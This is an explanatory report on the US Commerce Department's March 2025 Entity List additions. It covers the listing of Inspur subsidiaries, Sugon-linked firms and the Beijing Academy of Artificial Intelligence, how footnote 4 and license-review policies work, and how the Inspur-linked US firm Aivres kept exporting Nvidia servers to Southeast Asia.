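# The March 2025 US Entity List additions: Inspur subsidiaries, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and about 80 others

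## Who was added in March 2025, and what does a listing do?

The Entity List is the US government's list of foreign organisations and people to whom exports of US technology need a license. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, maintains it. On 25 March 2025 BIS announced 80 additions, more than 50 of them Chinese. They included six subsidiaries of the Chinese server maker Inspur, four companies that BIS tied to the supercomputer maker Sugon, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. Others included Chinese aircraft design institutes, trading firms in Pakistan and aviation companies in South Africa. These were the first listings of President Trump's second term, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Over 80 Companies to Entity List* (2025).

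BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

### How a name gets on the list

The legal test is in section 744.11 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that determine which goods, software and technology need a license and for whom. BIS may list a foreign party if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has acted, is acting, or poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction.

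In *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, BIS gives five examples of conduct that can meet the test:

- supporting terrorists
- strengthening the military of a state that sponsors terrorism
- developing or supplying conventional weapons against US interests
- obstructing a US check on how a buyer uses exported goods
- behaving in a way that creates a risk of export violations.

The examples are illustrative, and none concerns supercomputers or artificial intelligence (AI). In the March 2025 rules, BIS cited section 744.11 generally and did not rely on any one example. A listing does not mean that the party broke US law. The conduct behind a listing need not even involve goods that the EAR cover, as BIS explains in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025).

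The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury also sit on it. The committee adds a party by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or modify an entry, so one department can keep a party on the list even if all the others want to remove it. A listed party can ask in writing for removal, with supporting documents. The committee has 30 days from receipt to review the request, and the restrictions stay in force in the meantime.

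The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS add entities to the list without advance notice or public comment. The rule that listed Inspur's subsidiaries and BAAI took effect the day BIS announced it, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Goods already aboard a carrier that day had until 24 April to complete their journey without a new license.

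BIS gave a sentence or two of reasons for each group of additions and published almost none of the underlying facts. In a law review comment, Moloney (2025) argues that the committee should give listed parties fact-based justifications and cite the specific provisions of the 2018 act behind its concerns.

### What a license requirement means for a seller

BIS imposed a license requirement on the March 2025 additions for "all items subject to the EAR". That phrase covers far more than sensitive technology. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, it includes:

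- everything located in the United States, and everything of US origin wherever in the world it is
- foreign-made goods containing more than a set share of controlled US content, generally 25 percent of the value for goods going to China (some high-performance computers have no minimum share)
- certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology or software.

The license requirement also covers ordinary goods that do not appear on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of sensitive items. Sellers can ship many of these goods to an unlisted Chinese company without a license, but they need one once BIS lists the company. The requirement applies whether the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user, and license exceptions are generally unavailable. A seller who ships without a required license risks civil and criminal penalties.

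The restriction covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It does not ban all dealings with a listed party, but BIS tells US companies to treat any such dealing as a warning sign. Published information, published software and the results of fundamental research mostly fall outside the EAR, so BAAI's researchers can still read American papers and download published code.

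A listing also applies only to the legal entity it names and that entity's branches. A separately incorporated subsidiary can still buy unless it acts as a front or agent for the listed company. This is why BIS could list six Inspur subsidiaries in 2025 even though their parent, Inspur Group, had been on the list since March 2023. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which applied the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November and, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), extended the suspension through 10 January 2027.

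### Footnote 4 and goods made outside the United States

Twelve of the 80 additions carry a footnote 4 designation, which extends the license requirement to certain goods made abroad with US technology. BIS introduced the designation in October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which widened the controls on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese entities already on the list.

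Footnote 4 has two conditions that BIS requires a seller to check, one about how the item was made and the other about where it is going. In a hypothetical example, a company in Taiwan sells a network chip that contains no American parts.

1. The chip factory made it with an etching machine that is itself a product of US-origin technology in one of the specified categories, which cover electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security. The machine is essential to production, so the chip meets the production condition. Essential testing equipment would have the same effect.
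2. The chip company sells to a circuit-board maker in Malaysia, knowing that the boards will go to Inspur Electronic Information Industry Co., Ltd. (Inspur Electronic), a server maker with a footnote 4 designation. That knowledge meets the end-user condition, even though Inspur Electronic is not buying the chip itself.
3. The chip is now "subject to the EAR". The Taiwanese company needs a US license to ship it to Malaysia.

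The same chip has no US content to count towards the 25 percent threshold, so without footnote 4 it would fall outside the EAR unless another rule covered it. BIS has separate foreign-made goods rules for advanced computing chips and for supercomputers in China, and those applied before March 2025 whether or not the buyer was on the Entity List. So for a server maker, footnote 4 matters most for the ordinary components around the advanced chips, such as network chips, memory and circuit boards.

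### Policy of denial and presumption of denial

Each entry also gives the policy BIS will use to review license applications. Under a policy of denial, BIS generally refuses them. Under a presumption of denial, BIS presumes it will refuse, but the applicant can try to rebut that presumption. If several review policies apply to an application and any of them requires denial, BIS denies it.

The six Inspur subsidiaries and the four companies tied to Sugon face a policy of denial. BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology face the more lenient presumption of denial, although BIS accused them of developing AI models and chips for defence purposes. BIS gave no reason for the difference. The remaining 68 additions also face a presumption of denial, the most common standard on the list.

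It is less clear how firm a presumption of denial is in practice. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS approved a majority of the license applications it received for listed companies based in China from January 2018 through December 2023. BIS (2024) published additional context on these figures, which are a poor guide to a new applicant's chances. Most companies do not apply when they expect a refusal, and many of the approvals reflected special policies that BIS set in 2019 and 2020 for the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs* reports that a House committee recommended that BIS or Congress define the presumption to mean refusal in essentially every case.

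### Two rules, 82 entries and 80 entities

BIS made the additions through two rules, both published in the Federal Register on 28 March 2025. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) took effect on 25 March and has 12 entries, all of which carry footnote 4. *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) has 70 entries, took effect on 28 March and does not use footnote 4.

| Destination | 12-entry rule | 70-entry rule | Total entries | Separate entities |
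|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 | 42 | 53 | 53 |
| Taiwan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| South Africa | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Iran | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 (counted under China) |
| Total | 12 | 70 | 82 | 80 |

The rules contain 82 entries but only 80 entities because BIS entered one man and his company twice. Mohammad Reza Rajabi and Silk Road Trading Company Ltd. have addresses in both Shenzhen and Iran, and so appear under both countries. (The 70-entry rule also revises four existing entries, under four countries, for a single company, Dart Aviation. Those are not additions.)

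Published totals vary accordingly. Thompson Hine's "over 80 companies" matches the number of entries, though these include a university, several research institutes and Rajabi himself as well as companies. *Additions to Entity List*, by the law firm Fredrikson, counts 80 entities, "including 54 from China". The figure of 54 is correct if it includes Inspur Taiwan, the only entry under Taiwan; otherwise the number is 53.

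### The reasons BIS gave

In its press release, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), BIS sorted the 80 entities into eight groups. The reasons below are the government's allegations, and some of the detail comes from the rules.

- 12 entities, 11 in China and one in Taiwan, for developing advanced AI, supercomputers and high-performance AI chips for users close to China's military industry. These are the 12 with footnote 4.
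- 13 entities, 12 in Pakistan and one in China, for contributing to nuclear activities outside international safeguards. The rule identifies the activities as Pakistan's.
- Seven entities, all in Pakistan, for contributing to that country's ballistic missile programme.
- 27 Chinese entities for acquiring, or trying to acquire, US goods in support of China's military modernisation, including work on hypersonic weapons. The group includes the Air Force Engineering University, the Chengdu Aircraft Design and Research Institute and the Beijing Graphene Institute.
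- Seven Chinese entities for acquiring, or trying to acquire, US goods to advance China's quantum technology, which has military applications. Two of them, both named Scikro, had supplied dilution refrigerators, which cool quantum systems, to parties already on the list and to defence-related organisations.
- Two Chinese companies, Singleton (Suzhou) Electronics Technology and Suzhou SIP Hi-Tech Precision Electronics, for sales connected with Huawei and its chip affiliate HiSilicon.
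- Rajabi and Silk Road, for attempting to procure US goods for Iran's defence industry and drone programmes.
- Ten entities in China, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, for links to the Test Flying Academy of South Africa and to the training of Chinese military forces using Western and NATO sources. BIS had listed the academy itself in June 2023.

The press release and the rules do not always match. In the release, BIS said the two Suzhou companies sold products to listed parties, including Huawei and HiSilicon. In the rule, it said they sell to Chinese companies that supply those parties. Some press coverage repeated the release's version, including Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*, which reported that the two had supplied restricted components to Huawei and HiSilicon. The rule's wording is the safer guide to the charge because the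 rule is the legal instrument.

The release also doesn't mention Pakistan, which accounts for 19 of the 80 additions, more than any country except China. It names only China, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa, Iran and Taiwan, followed by "and others".

For the 27 military entities, the release emphasises hypersonic weapons, but the rule lists broader grounds, any one of which could apply: working on hypersonic weapons, modelling vehicles in hypersonic flight, using proprietary software to model weapons, or otherwise supporting "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. BIS did not indicate which ground applies to which entity, so the rule does not establish that the Beijing Graphene Institute, for example, worked on hypersonic weapons.

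Similarly, the release combines three accusations in its single description of the 12 computing entities. In the rule, BIS accused BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom of developing large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. It accused the Inspur subsidiaries of contributing to supercomputers for military use. It accused the other four companies of manufacturing for Sugon and helping to develop exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second.

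### How many were listed "for chips and AI"?

There is no single answer, because BIS did not use "chips and AI" as a category. The count of additions under China depends on which groups a writer includes:

- 11, with only the Chinese entries in the 12-entry rule
- 18, with the seven quantum entities as well
- 20, with the two companies linked to Huawei's supply chain
- more than 20, with chip companies from the military group, such as Xi'an Xiangteng Microelectronics Technology.

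Including Inspur Taiwan raises each figure by one. Even 11 is too high if "chips and AI" refers to what BIS accused the entities of doing rather than to their industry. BIS accused only BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom of developing AI models and chips, and listed the other nine over supercomputers. A count of chip companies would also include Chongqing Southwest Integrated Circuit Design, from the quantum group, but not the two refrigerator suppliers.

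## Why were Inspur's subsidiaries listed, and did it cut off their supply?

BIS listed the six Inspur subsidiaries and four companies tied to Sugon, ten of the 12 computing entities, over supercomputers. License applications for exports to any of the ten face a policy of denial. The listing did not cover Aivres, a California server company with reported ties to Inspur. Aivres kept exporting computers with Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies used them.

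### What BIS accused the ten companies of doing

BIS alleged that the six Inspur subsidiaries contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, "particularly by acquiring or attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items". It said the items were for supercomputer projects for "the Chinese government and/or military". This wording covers an unsuccessful attempt to buy, and might also cover a purchase for a civilian government project. BIS did not name a machine, customer, US component or date.

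The other four companies are Nettrix Information Industry, Suma Technology, Suma-USI Electronics and Henan Dingxin Information Industry. BIS alleged that they were involved in developing China's exascale supercomputers and that they provided "significant manufacturing capabilities" to Sugon, which it had listed in June 2019 for building supercomputers for military users. BIS did not say that any of the four sold directly to the military, so the charge against them depends heavily on the earlier one against Sugon.

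### Exascale computing and weapons design

The exascale threshold of 10^18 calculations a second normally refers to calculations on 64-bit numbers, which are precise to about 16 digits.

The military concern is the use of computers to simulate nuclear explosions or the air around a hypersonic missile. The program divides space into small cells and calculates the pressure, temperature and movement in each cell over many short time steps. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many, and the program usually has to halve the time step too, so twice the detail takes about 16 times as many calculations. A machine 1,000 times faster can therefore use cells only about 5.6 times narrower in the same running time.

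Weapons designers value this speed because simulation can replace some physical tests, including nuclear tests. Scientists also use exascale machines for weather, climate and materials research, so owning one does not prove a military purpose.

Supercomputers and AI servers can both use large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, joined by fast networks. A company that builds one kind of machine has many of the skills and suppliers it needs for the other.

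AI servers and supercomputers differ mainly in numerical precision. AI models can work with 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, while supercomputers are usually rated on 64-bit ones. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) chips can perform roughly 10^18 calculations a second on 4-bit numbers but only about 3 × 10^15 on 64-bit ones, so reaching exascale by the 64-bit measure would take more than 300 racks. Inspur's large AI server business is therefore not evidence that it built supercomputers for the military, although many of the same US parts could go into either.

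### The gap after the 2023 listing

BIS listed Inspur Group on 2 March 2023 but did not list the subsidiaries that BIS named two years later. Those subsidiaries could generally still buy US goods under what DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) calls the "legally distinct" standard.

This mattered most for Inspur Electronic, the server maker. US rules already barred sales of Nvidia's best chips to any buyer in China, but Inspur Electronic could still buy many less advanced products. It reportedly built AI systems with the scaled-down chips that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). BTW Media's *Nvidia adapts AI flagship chip for China amidst U.S. export controls* describes Nvidia's plan to work with Inspur as a distributor for the B20, a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market.

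SiliconANGLE also sets out the ownership chain:

1. Inspur Group owns about one third of Inspur Electronic.
2. Inspur Electronic wholly owns Aivres.

Similarly, Nettrix stayed off the list for almost six years after BIS listed Sugon. On the day of the March 2025 announcement, Bishop (2025) noted in *US closes some tech export control loopholes; Support for private business; DeepSeek* that the New York Times had reported in 2024 on how Nettrix was exploiting loopholes. Bishop called Nettrix an "effective cutout", or go-between, for Sugon. BIS made a narrower charge, citing manufacturing for Sugon and exascale work, and did not call Nettrix a front.

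### Did the March 2025 listing close the loophole?

Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, said the action closed known loopholes on chip sales to Inspur and Sugon. He added that the "whole complex" would now come under the controls on foreign-made goods. The Tom's Hardware headline also referred to closing subsidiary loopholes.

They were right about the companies BIS named. Inspur Electronic and Nettrix could no longer rely on being legally separate from a listed company. But the claim about the whole complex was too broad, because BIS applied the license requirement and the footnote 4 designation to named companies, and Aivres was not one of them.

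Aivres was a renamed Inspur subsidiary. According to Asia Times, Inspur Electronic's interim report of August 2023 called its wholly owned US distribution unit Aivres Systems, while an earlier filing had called it Inspur Systems. The company's next annual report, in April 2024, no longer mentioned Aivres or its US operations. IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) reports that the New York Times found Aivres kept the same offices and workforce after the name change.

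BIS may not have been able to list Aivres as it listed the others. The section of the Export Control Reform Act that BIS cites as its authority provides for a list of "foreign persons", and Aivres is a US company. A sale from Nvidia to Aivres inside the United States is also not an export.

### What investigators found about Aivres

A New York Times investigation published in September 2026 found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, Asia Times reported. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips. Chinese customers, including the technology companies ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers.

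The newspaper examined thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts. Its reporters visited sites in California and Asia and spoke to over a dozen people, including technology executives, analysts, and current and former officials. The export figures came from trade records that the newspaper analysed with ImportGenius, a trade data company.

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the newspaper that the company does not support product diversion. He said it sells only to well-known partners that work with it to ensure sales comply with US export rules. Asia Times and IANS report no reply from Aivres.

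The $5.6 billion covers 23 months, 12 of them before April 2025. Without a breakdown, it is unclear whether exports rose or fell after the March 2025 listing. Much of the $3 billion in Blackwell computers probably left the United States after the listing, because Nvidia began shipping Blackwell systems in quantity only around the end of 2024. The investigation itself did not make this finding.

The exports were not necessarily illegal. Aivres was not on the Entity List, but IANS points out that US law also bars companies from buying restricted products on behalf of a listed one. The legality of the exports therefore depends partly on whether Aivres was buying and selling for itself or for Inspur. Four officials told the New York Times that the federal government had begun looking into Aivres's business, but it was not clear where the inquiry stood.

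CBS News returned to the subject on 25 November 2026, reporting in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California, including Aivres, have Chinese ownership. Nvidia still listed Aivres as an "elite" partner, the highest tier of its partnership programme, according to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026). CBS took its figures for Aivres's exports from the New York Times, so they do not independently confirm the $5.6 billion.

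The other company, RiCloud AI, has a different Chinese parent, Yuxing InfoTech. Nvidia classifies its sales to RiCloud as domestic US sales. The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

### Use in Southeast Asia and diversion into China

Some reports confuse two different things:

- **Remote use.** A data centre in Southeast Asia keeps the servers, and a Chinese company uses them over the internet.
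- **Diversion.** Someone moves the servers into China, in breach of US export controls unless they have a license.

IANS said the servers in the New York Times investigation went to Southeast Asia and were then "diverted to China". Asia Times instead described Chinese companies leasing remote access to servers in Southeast Asia, and said this arrangement was at the centre of the dispute over Aivres. The Asia Times account is more detailed and safer to follow. On that account, the $5.6 billion does not measure smuggling into China.

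Coverage of the Wall Street Journal's November 2025 investigation shows the same confusion. The newspaper traced 32 server racks, containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips, from Aivres to Indonesia. A company in Jakarta operated them, and the Shanghai startup INF Tech gained access to them. Tom's Hardware reported that lawyers described the arrangement as legal. Yet PC Gamer wrote that the racks "made their way to China", and Asia Times later said that the Journal had found Aivres servers diverted there.

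Remote use can still defeat much of the purpose of a chip ban, because access to computing power matters more for training a model than where the machine is. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance used Nvidia GPUs in Southeast Asian data centres to train their Qwen and Doubao models, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

### Would the Affiliates Rule have caught Aivres?

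The listing probably would not have cut off the subsidiaries' supply even if BIS had kept the rule in force. The rule's 50 percent test adds together the stakes of all listed owners. The table applies this test to Inspur's ownership chain, using the stakes SiliconANGLE reported.

| Company | Reported owner | On the Entity List by name? | Caught by the Affiliates Rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspur Electronic | Inspur Group, about 33% | Yes, since March 2025 | Not through Inspur Group's stake alone |
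| A foreign company wholly owned by Inspur Electronic | Inspur Electronic, 100% | Only if BIS names it | Yes, when the rule is in force |
| Aivres | Inspur Electronic, 100% | No | Probably not, because it is a US company |

Naming Inspur Electronic in March 2025 was important because Inspur Group's one-third stake would not have brought it under the Affiliates Rule. The listing also meant that the rule could apply to foreign companies in which Inspur Electronic holds at least half the shares.

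Aivres meets the ownership test, but the rule appears to cover only foreign companies. BIS's wording is inconsistent. Its abstract for *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* refers to "any entity" in which listed parties own at least 50 percent. But the rule published in the Federal Register (2025) lets "non-listed foreign affiliates" apply for a modification, "regardless of the foreign country where they are located". Law firms also read the rule as covering only foreign companies, including Squire Patton Boggs in *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates*.

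There is also some dispute about who owns Aivres:

- Asia Times says that the Wall Street Journal put Inspur's stake in Aivres at 33 percent, below the threshold. PC Gamer, citing the same newspaper, says that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent. PC Gamer's version matches the chain that SiliconANGLE reported, so Asia Times seems to have left out a step.
- A columnist on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney says that Aivres is now a sister company of Inspur Electronic, not a subsidiary.
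- Some Chinese commentators claim that the state-owned China Greatwall Technology Group now controls Aivres. They cite no official announcement.

None of these versions would make Aivres a foreign company.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, during a trade truce with China (*Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, 2025). BIS then extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, and could extend it again or change the rule. BIS has said it will consider the public comments on the rule in future rulemaking.

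### Later controls on the Southeast Asian route

BIS has since turned to controls that depend less on who owns the exporter. In May 2026 it issued guidance on sales of advanced computing products to companies whose ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. Asia Times reported that chipmakers need a license for these sales even if the buyer is elsewhere. This would cover sales to a ByteDance-owned data centre in Malaysia, but not necessarily sales to a Malaysian company that rented servers to ByteDance.

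A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the rental arrangement directly. BIS presented it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. It has two main parts that affect Aivres's business, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains:

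- Sellers need a license for advanced computing products used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- Sellers also need a license to send these products to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying customers that have US headquarters.

Nvidia reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). That month, BIS also added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List over the risk of chip diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) does not name Aivres among the seven.

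These controls could restrict Aivres's exports far more than the March 2025 listing did, because they apply to the destination and the final customer. They took effect nine months after the period the New York Times examined, so the newspaper's figures cannot measure their effect.

### Inspur's business since the listing

It is harder to tell how much the listing hurt Inspur Electronic itself. Asia Times reported that the company's shares fell 3.8 percent, to 74.74 yuan, on the first trading day after the New York Times report. That drop is weak evidence because it covers only one day and reflects news about Aivres that came 18 months after the listing.

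The Eastmoney columnist argued that Aivres had given Inspur time to move from Nvidia chips to Chinese ones. He expected sanctions on Aivres to strain the wider Inspur group's supply of high-end GPUs. He did not expect them to hurt Inspur Electronic's shares, because he no longer considered Aivres its subsidiary.

Inspur had alternatives to Nvidia. Chinese chip companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI server market in 2025, against Nvidia's 55 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC, cited by eWeek. The figures cover the whole market and do not show how many servers with Chinese chips Inspur sold.

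Even if Inspur bought less from Nvidia after the listing, that would not be clear evidence that the listing worked. In April 2025, weeks after the listing, the US government began requiring a license to sell China the H20, the main scaled-down AI chip Nvidia then sold there. That requirement also applied to Inspur's unlisted Chinese competitors.

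## Why was a research institute listed, and what supports the military charge?

BIS said it listed BAAI for acquiring US goods to support China's military modernisation and for developing AI models and chips for defence. It published no evidence for these allegations. BAAI said the decision had no factual basis, but in the statements reported by news outlets it did not say whether it had done any military work. There is too little public evidence to tell which side is right.

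### A government-backed institute with open models

BAAI dates from November 2018, and its founding members include leading AI companies, universities and research institutes. It develops AI models, releases many of them for anyone to download, and holds an annual conference in Beijing.

The institute became widely known in 2021 for WuDao 2.0, a model that could write text and generate images. WuDao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-3, from OpenAI, had a tenth as many, although parameter counts are a poor guide to quality. BAAI's later work includes Emu3, which handles text, images and video, and BGE, a family of models that convert text into lists of numbers so that software can search the text by meaning. BAAI has also built a computer simulation of a worm's nervous system.

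BAAI has close ties to government. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the think tank IAPS, describes it as "government-backed". The Beijing Municipal Government has promoted BAAI as part of the city's plans for AI. In 2021 the city government said BAAI had a research team of more than 260, including 94 part-time "BAAI scholars", and aimed to become one of the world's top three AI research institutions within its first decade.

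Huang Tiejun, a senior figure at BAAI, has said its job is "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", according to *Huang Tiejun* (Brain-inspired Lab, Peking University, 2025). He described the companies BAAI has helped start as a by-product. None of this points to military work. Government support is common among civilian research bodies in China.

### What BIS alleged

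BIS set out the factual part of its charge against BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology in two sentences. It alleged that the two had acquired, and attempted to acquire, US-origin items in support of China's military modernisation, and that they had "developed large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes".

BIS did not name any model, chip, project, contract, customer or US item. It also accused the two bodies jointly, so it is unclear whether each developed both models and chips. The phrase "for defense purposes" could describe a system the armed forces commissioned, research for a defence company, or a general-purpose model that BIS believed BAAI intended for military users.

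BAAI does develop large models, so the open question is their purpose. The allegation about chips is harder to match to its known work. The city government's list of BAAI's achievements includes faster training of neural networks using "PCM", presumably phase-change memory, a type of memory chip. BAAI also runs Jiuding, a computing platform that supports AI chips of several designs. Neither amounts to developing an advanced computing chip. BIS may have had unpublished evidence, or this part of the charge may refer mainly to Beijing Innovation Wisdom.

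The End-User Review Committee needed "specific and articulable facts" to list BAAI, but BIS did not have to publish them. The lack of published detail therefore does not show that the committee had no evidence, but it does prevent outsiders from checking the charge. BAAI would also find it harder to write a request for removal, because it would not know which project or purchase prompted the allegation unless the committee told it privately.

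### Is Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology part of BAAI?

The two appear to be linked, but it is not clear whether BAAI owns the company. BIS did not describe their relationship.

The best public clue is the addresses in the rule. BIS gave two for BAAI, including unit B201D-1 on the third floor of Building 8, No. 1 Zhongguancun East Road. The only address BIS gave for Beijing Innovation Wisdom is unit B201C-1 on the same floor. The names are a weaker clue. BIS lists "Wisdom Technology" as the company's alias, and BAAI's Chinese name, Zhiyuan, combines the characters for "wisdom" and "source".

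If the company is a BAAI subsidiary, BIS had a practical reason to name it, because listing BAAI alone would not have covered it. But neighbouring offices do not prove that BAAI owns it, and BIS may have listed the company for its own work.

### BAAI's reply

The day after the announcement, BAAI said it was shocked that the US had listed a private, non-profit research institution, called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and urged the US authorities to withdraw it, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025).

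The institute also pointed to its record of open research. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reported that BAAI had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, and that its models had more than 600 million downloads worldwide. *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* (Chen) put the downloads at "nearly 600 million". Both download figures come from BAAI. Such totals usually include repeat and automated downloads, so they do not show how many people use the models.

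BAAI went further in a statement quoted in Global Times' *Ministries criticize US blacklisting of Chinese entities* (2025), saying that it shares all its research and technological achievements openly with the world. This is a general claim about BAAI's principles, though if literally true it would rule out a secret defence project. The Global Times and Cheng articles, both published by Chinese state media, do not quote BAAI on whether it had ever worked with the armed forces or a defence company.

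BAAI calls itself private and has been described as government-backed. Both can be true, because an institution can be legally separate from the state and still depend on its support. Neither description shows whether BAAI did military work.

### What do public military contracts show?

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

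Many of the winners were research institutions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and a group of seven universities with close defence ties won 114. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven. McFaul and colleagues do not mention BAAI when discussing the leading suppliers.

This is only weak evidence in BAAI's favour, for several reasons:

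- The study covers public notices only, and the PLA does not publish classified contracts.
- Some notices from January to April 2023 are missing.
- The closer analysis leaves out organisations that won a single contract.
- BAAI could have done military work as a subcontractor or through a joint project.
- BIS gave no dates, so the alleged work may have taken place before 2023.

BAAI's use of part-time scholars complicates any search of the records. These scholars presumably have main jobs elsewhere, so a university may hold the contract for a project they worked on. If a BAAI scholar worked on a military project at a university, that would not show that BAAI itself took part.

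The study also weakens one of BAAI's arguments by showing that civilian institutions can work for the military. East China Normal University won five military contracts, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that tracks the defence ties of Chinese universities, rates it "low risk". According to McFaul and colleagues, the vast majority of the research institutions and non-state companies in their data face no US sanctions. The US listed BAAI without publishing evidence that it had a military contract, but has not listed most of the institutions whose military contracts are publicly documented.

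Joint papers with military universities would be another possible sign of defence work, but weaker evidence than a contract, since researchers can collaborate on general problems such as image recognition. BIS cited no such papers in its notice.

Military use of BAAI's models would not prove the charge either, because BIS accused BAAI of developing models for defence purposes, and anyone, including the PLA, can download an openly released model. BAAI's 200 open models also do not rule out separate defence work that it never published.

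### What can BAAI still get from the United States?

The exemptions that let BAAI keep using published research and open code are in two sections of the EAR.

Under Section 734.7, technology or software is outside the EAR once it is publicly available without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on an open website counts, as does presenting it at a conference that the interested public can attend. The section also lets researchers send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers if they intend to publish it. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR.

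Section 734.8 exempts the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. It does not exempt equipment or unpublished technology that a US partner supplies to carry out the research.

| What BAAI might want | Does the supplier need a license? |
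|---|---|
| A server, network switch or laboratory instrument from the US | Yes, even for ordinary models |
| US commercial software that is not publicly available | Yes |
| A foreign-made chip that meets the footnote 4 conditions | Yes |
| Unpublished technology from a US partner | Yes, unless a research exemption applies |
| A published paper or openly posted code | Generally no |

The listing restricts what BAAI can receive, so it does not stop Americans from downloading BAAI's models.

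As with Inspur, the listing matters more for ordinary equipment than for the most advanced AI chips, which were already restricted. It is unclear which chips BAAI uses now. Its Jiuding platform could run on chips of different designs in 2022, which may have made American ones easier to replace.

A listing can also discourage work that the law allows. The University of Rochester's *Engagement with Institutions on the "Entity List"* advises staff on working with some listed institutions and on dealing with journals affiliated with them. Submitting a paper to an open journal would not normally require a license, but a researcher who has to check the university's guidance first may decide that it is not worth the trouble.

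### Does the listing hamper work on AI safety?

BAAI was one of the main Chinese contacts for foreign AI safety researchers before the listing. IAPS named it among the five most promising Chinese counterparts to the UK and US governments' AI safety institutes, and recommended working with it on international cooperation. Two of its annual conferences had included a forum on AI safety, with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna. It was also closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where mainly Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about extreme risks.

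According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, the first sign that China might set up its own safety institute came from a panel at BAAI's June 2024 conference. The American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject, and several of the Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions, including BAAI, that launched in February 2025. Its main function is to represent China in international discussions. BIS listed BAAI in March 2025.

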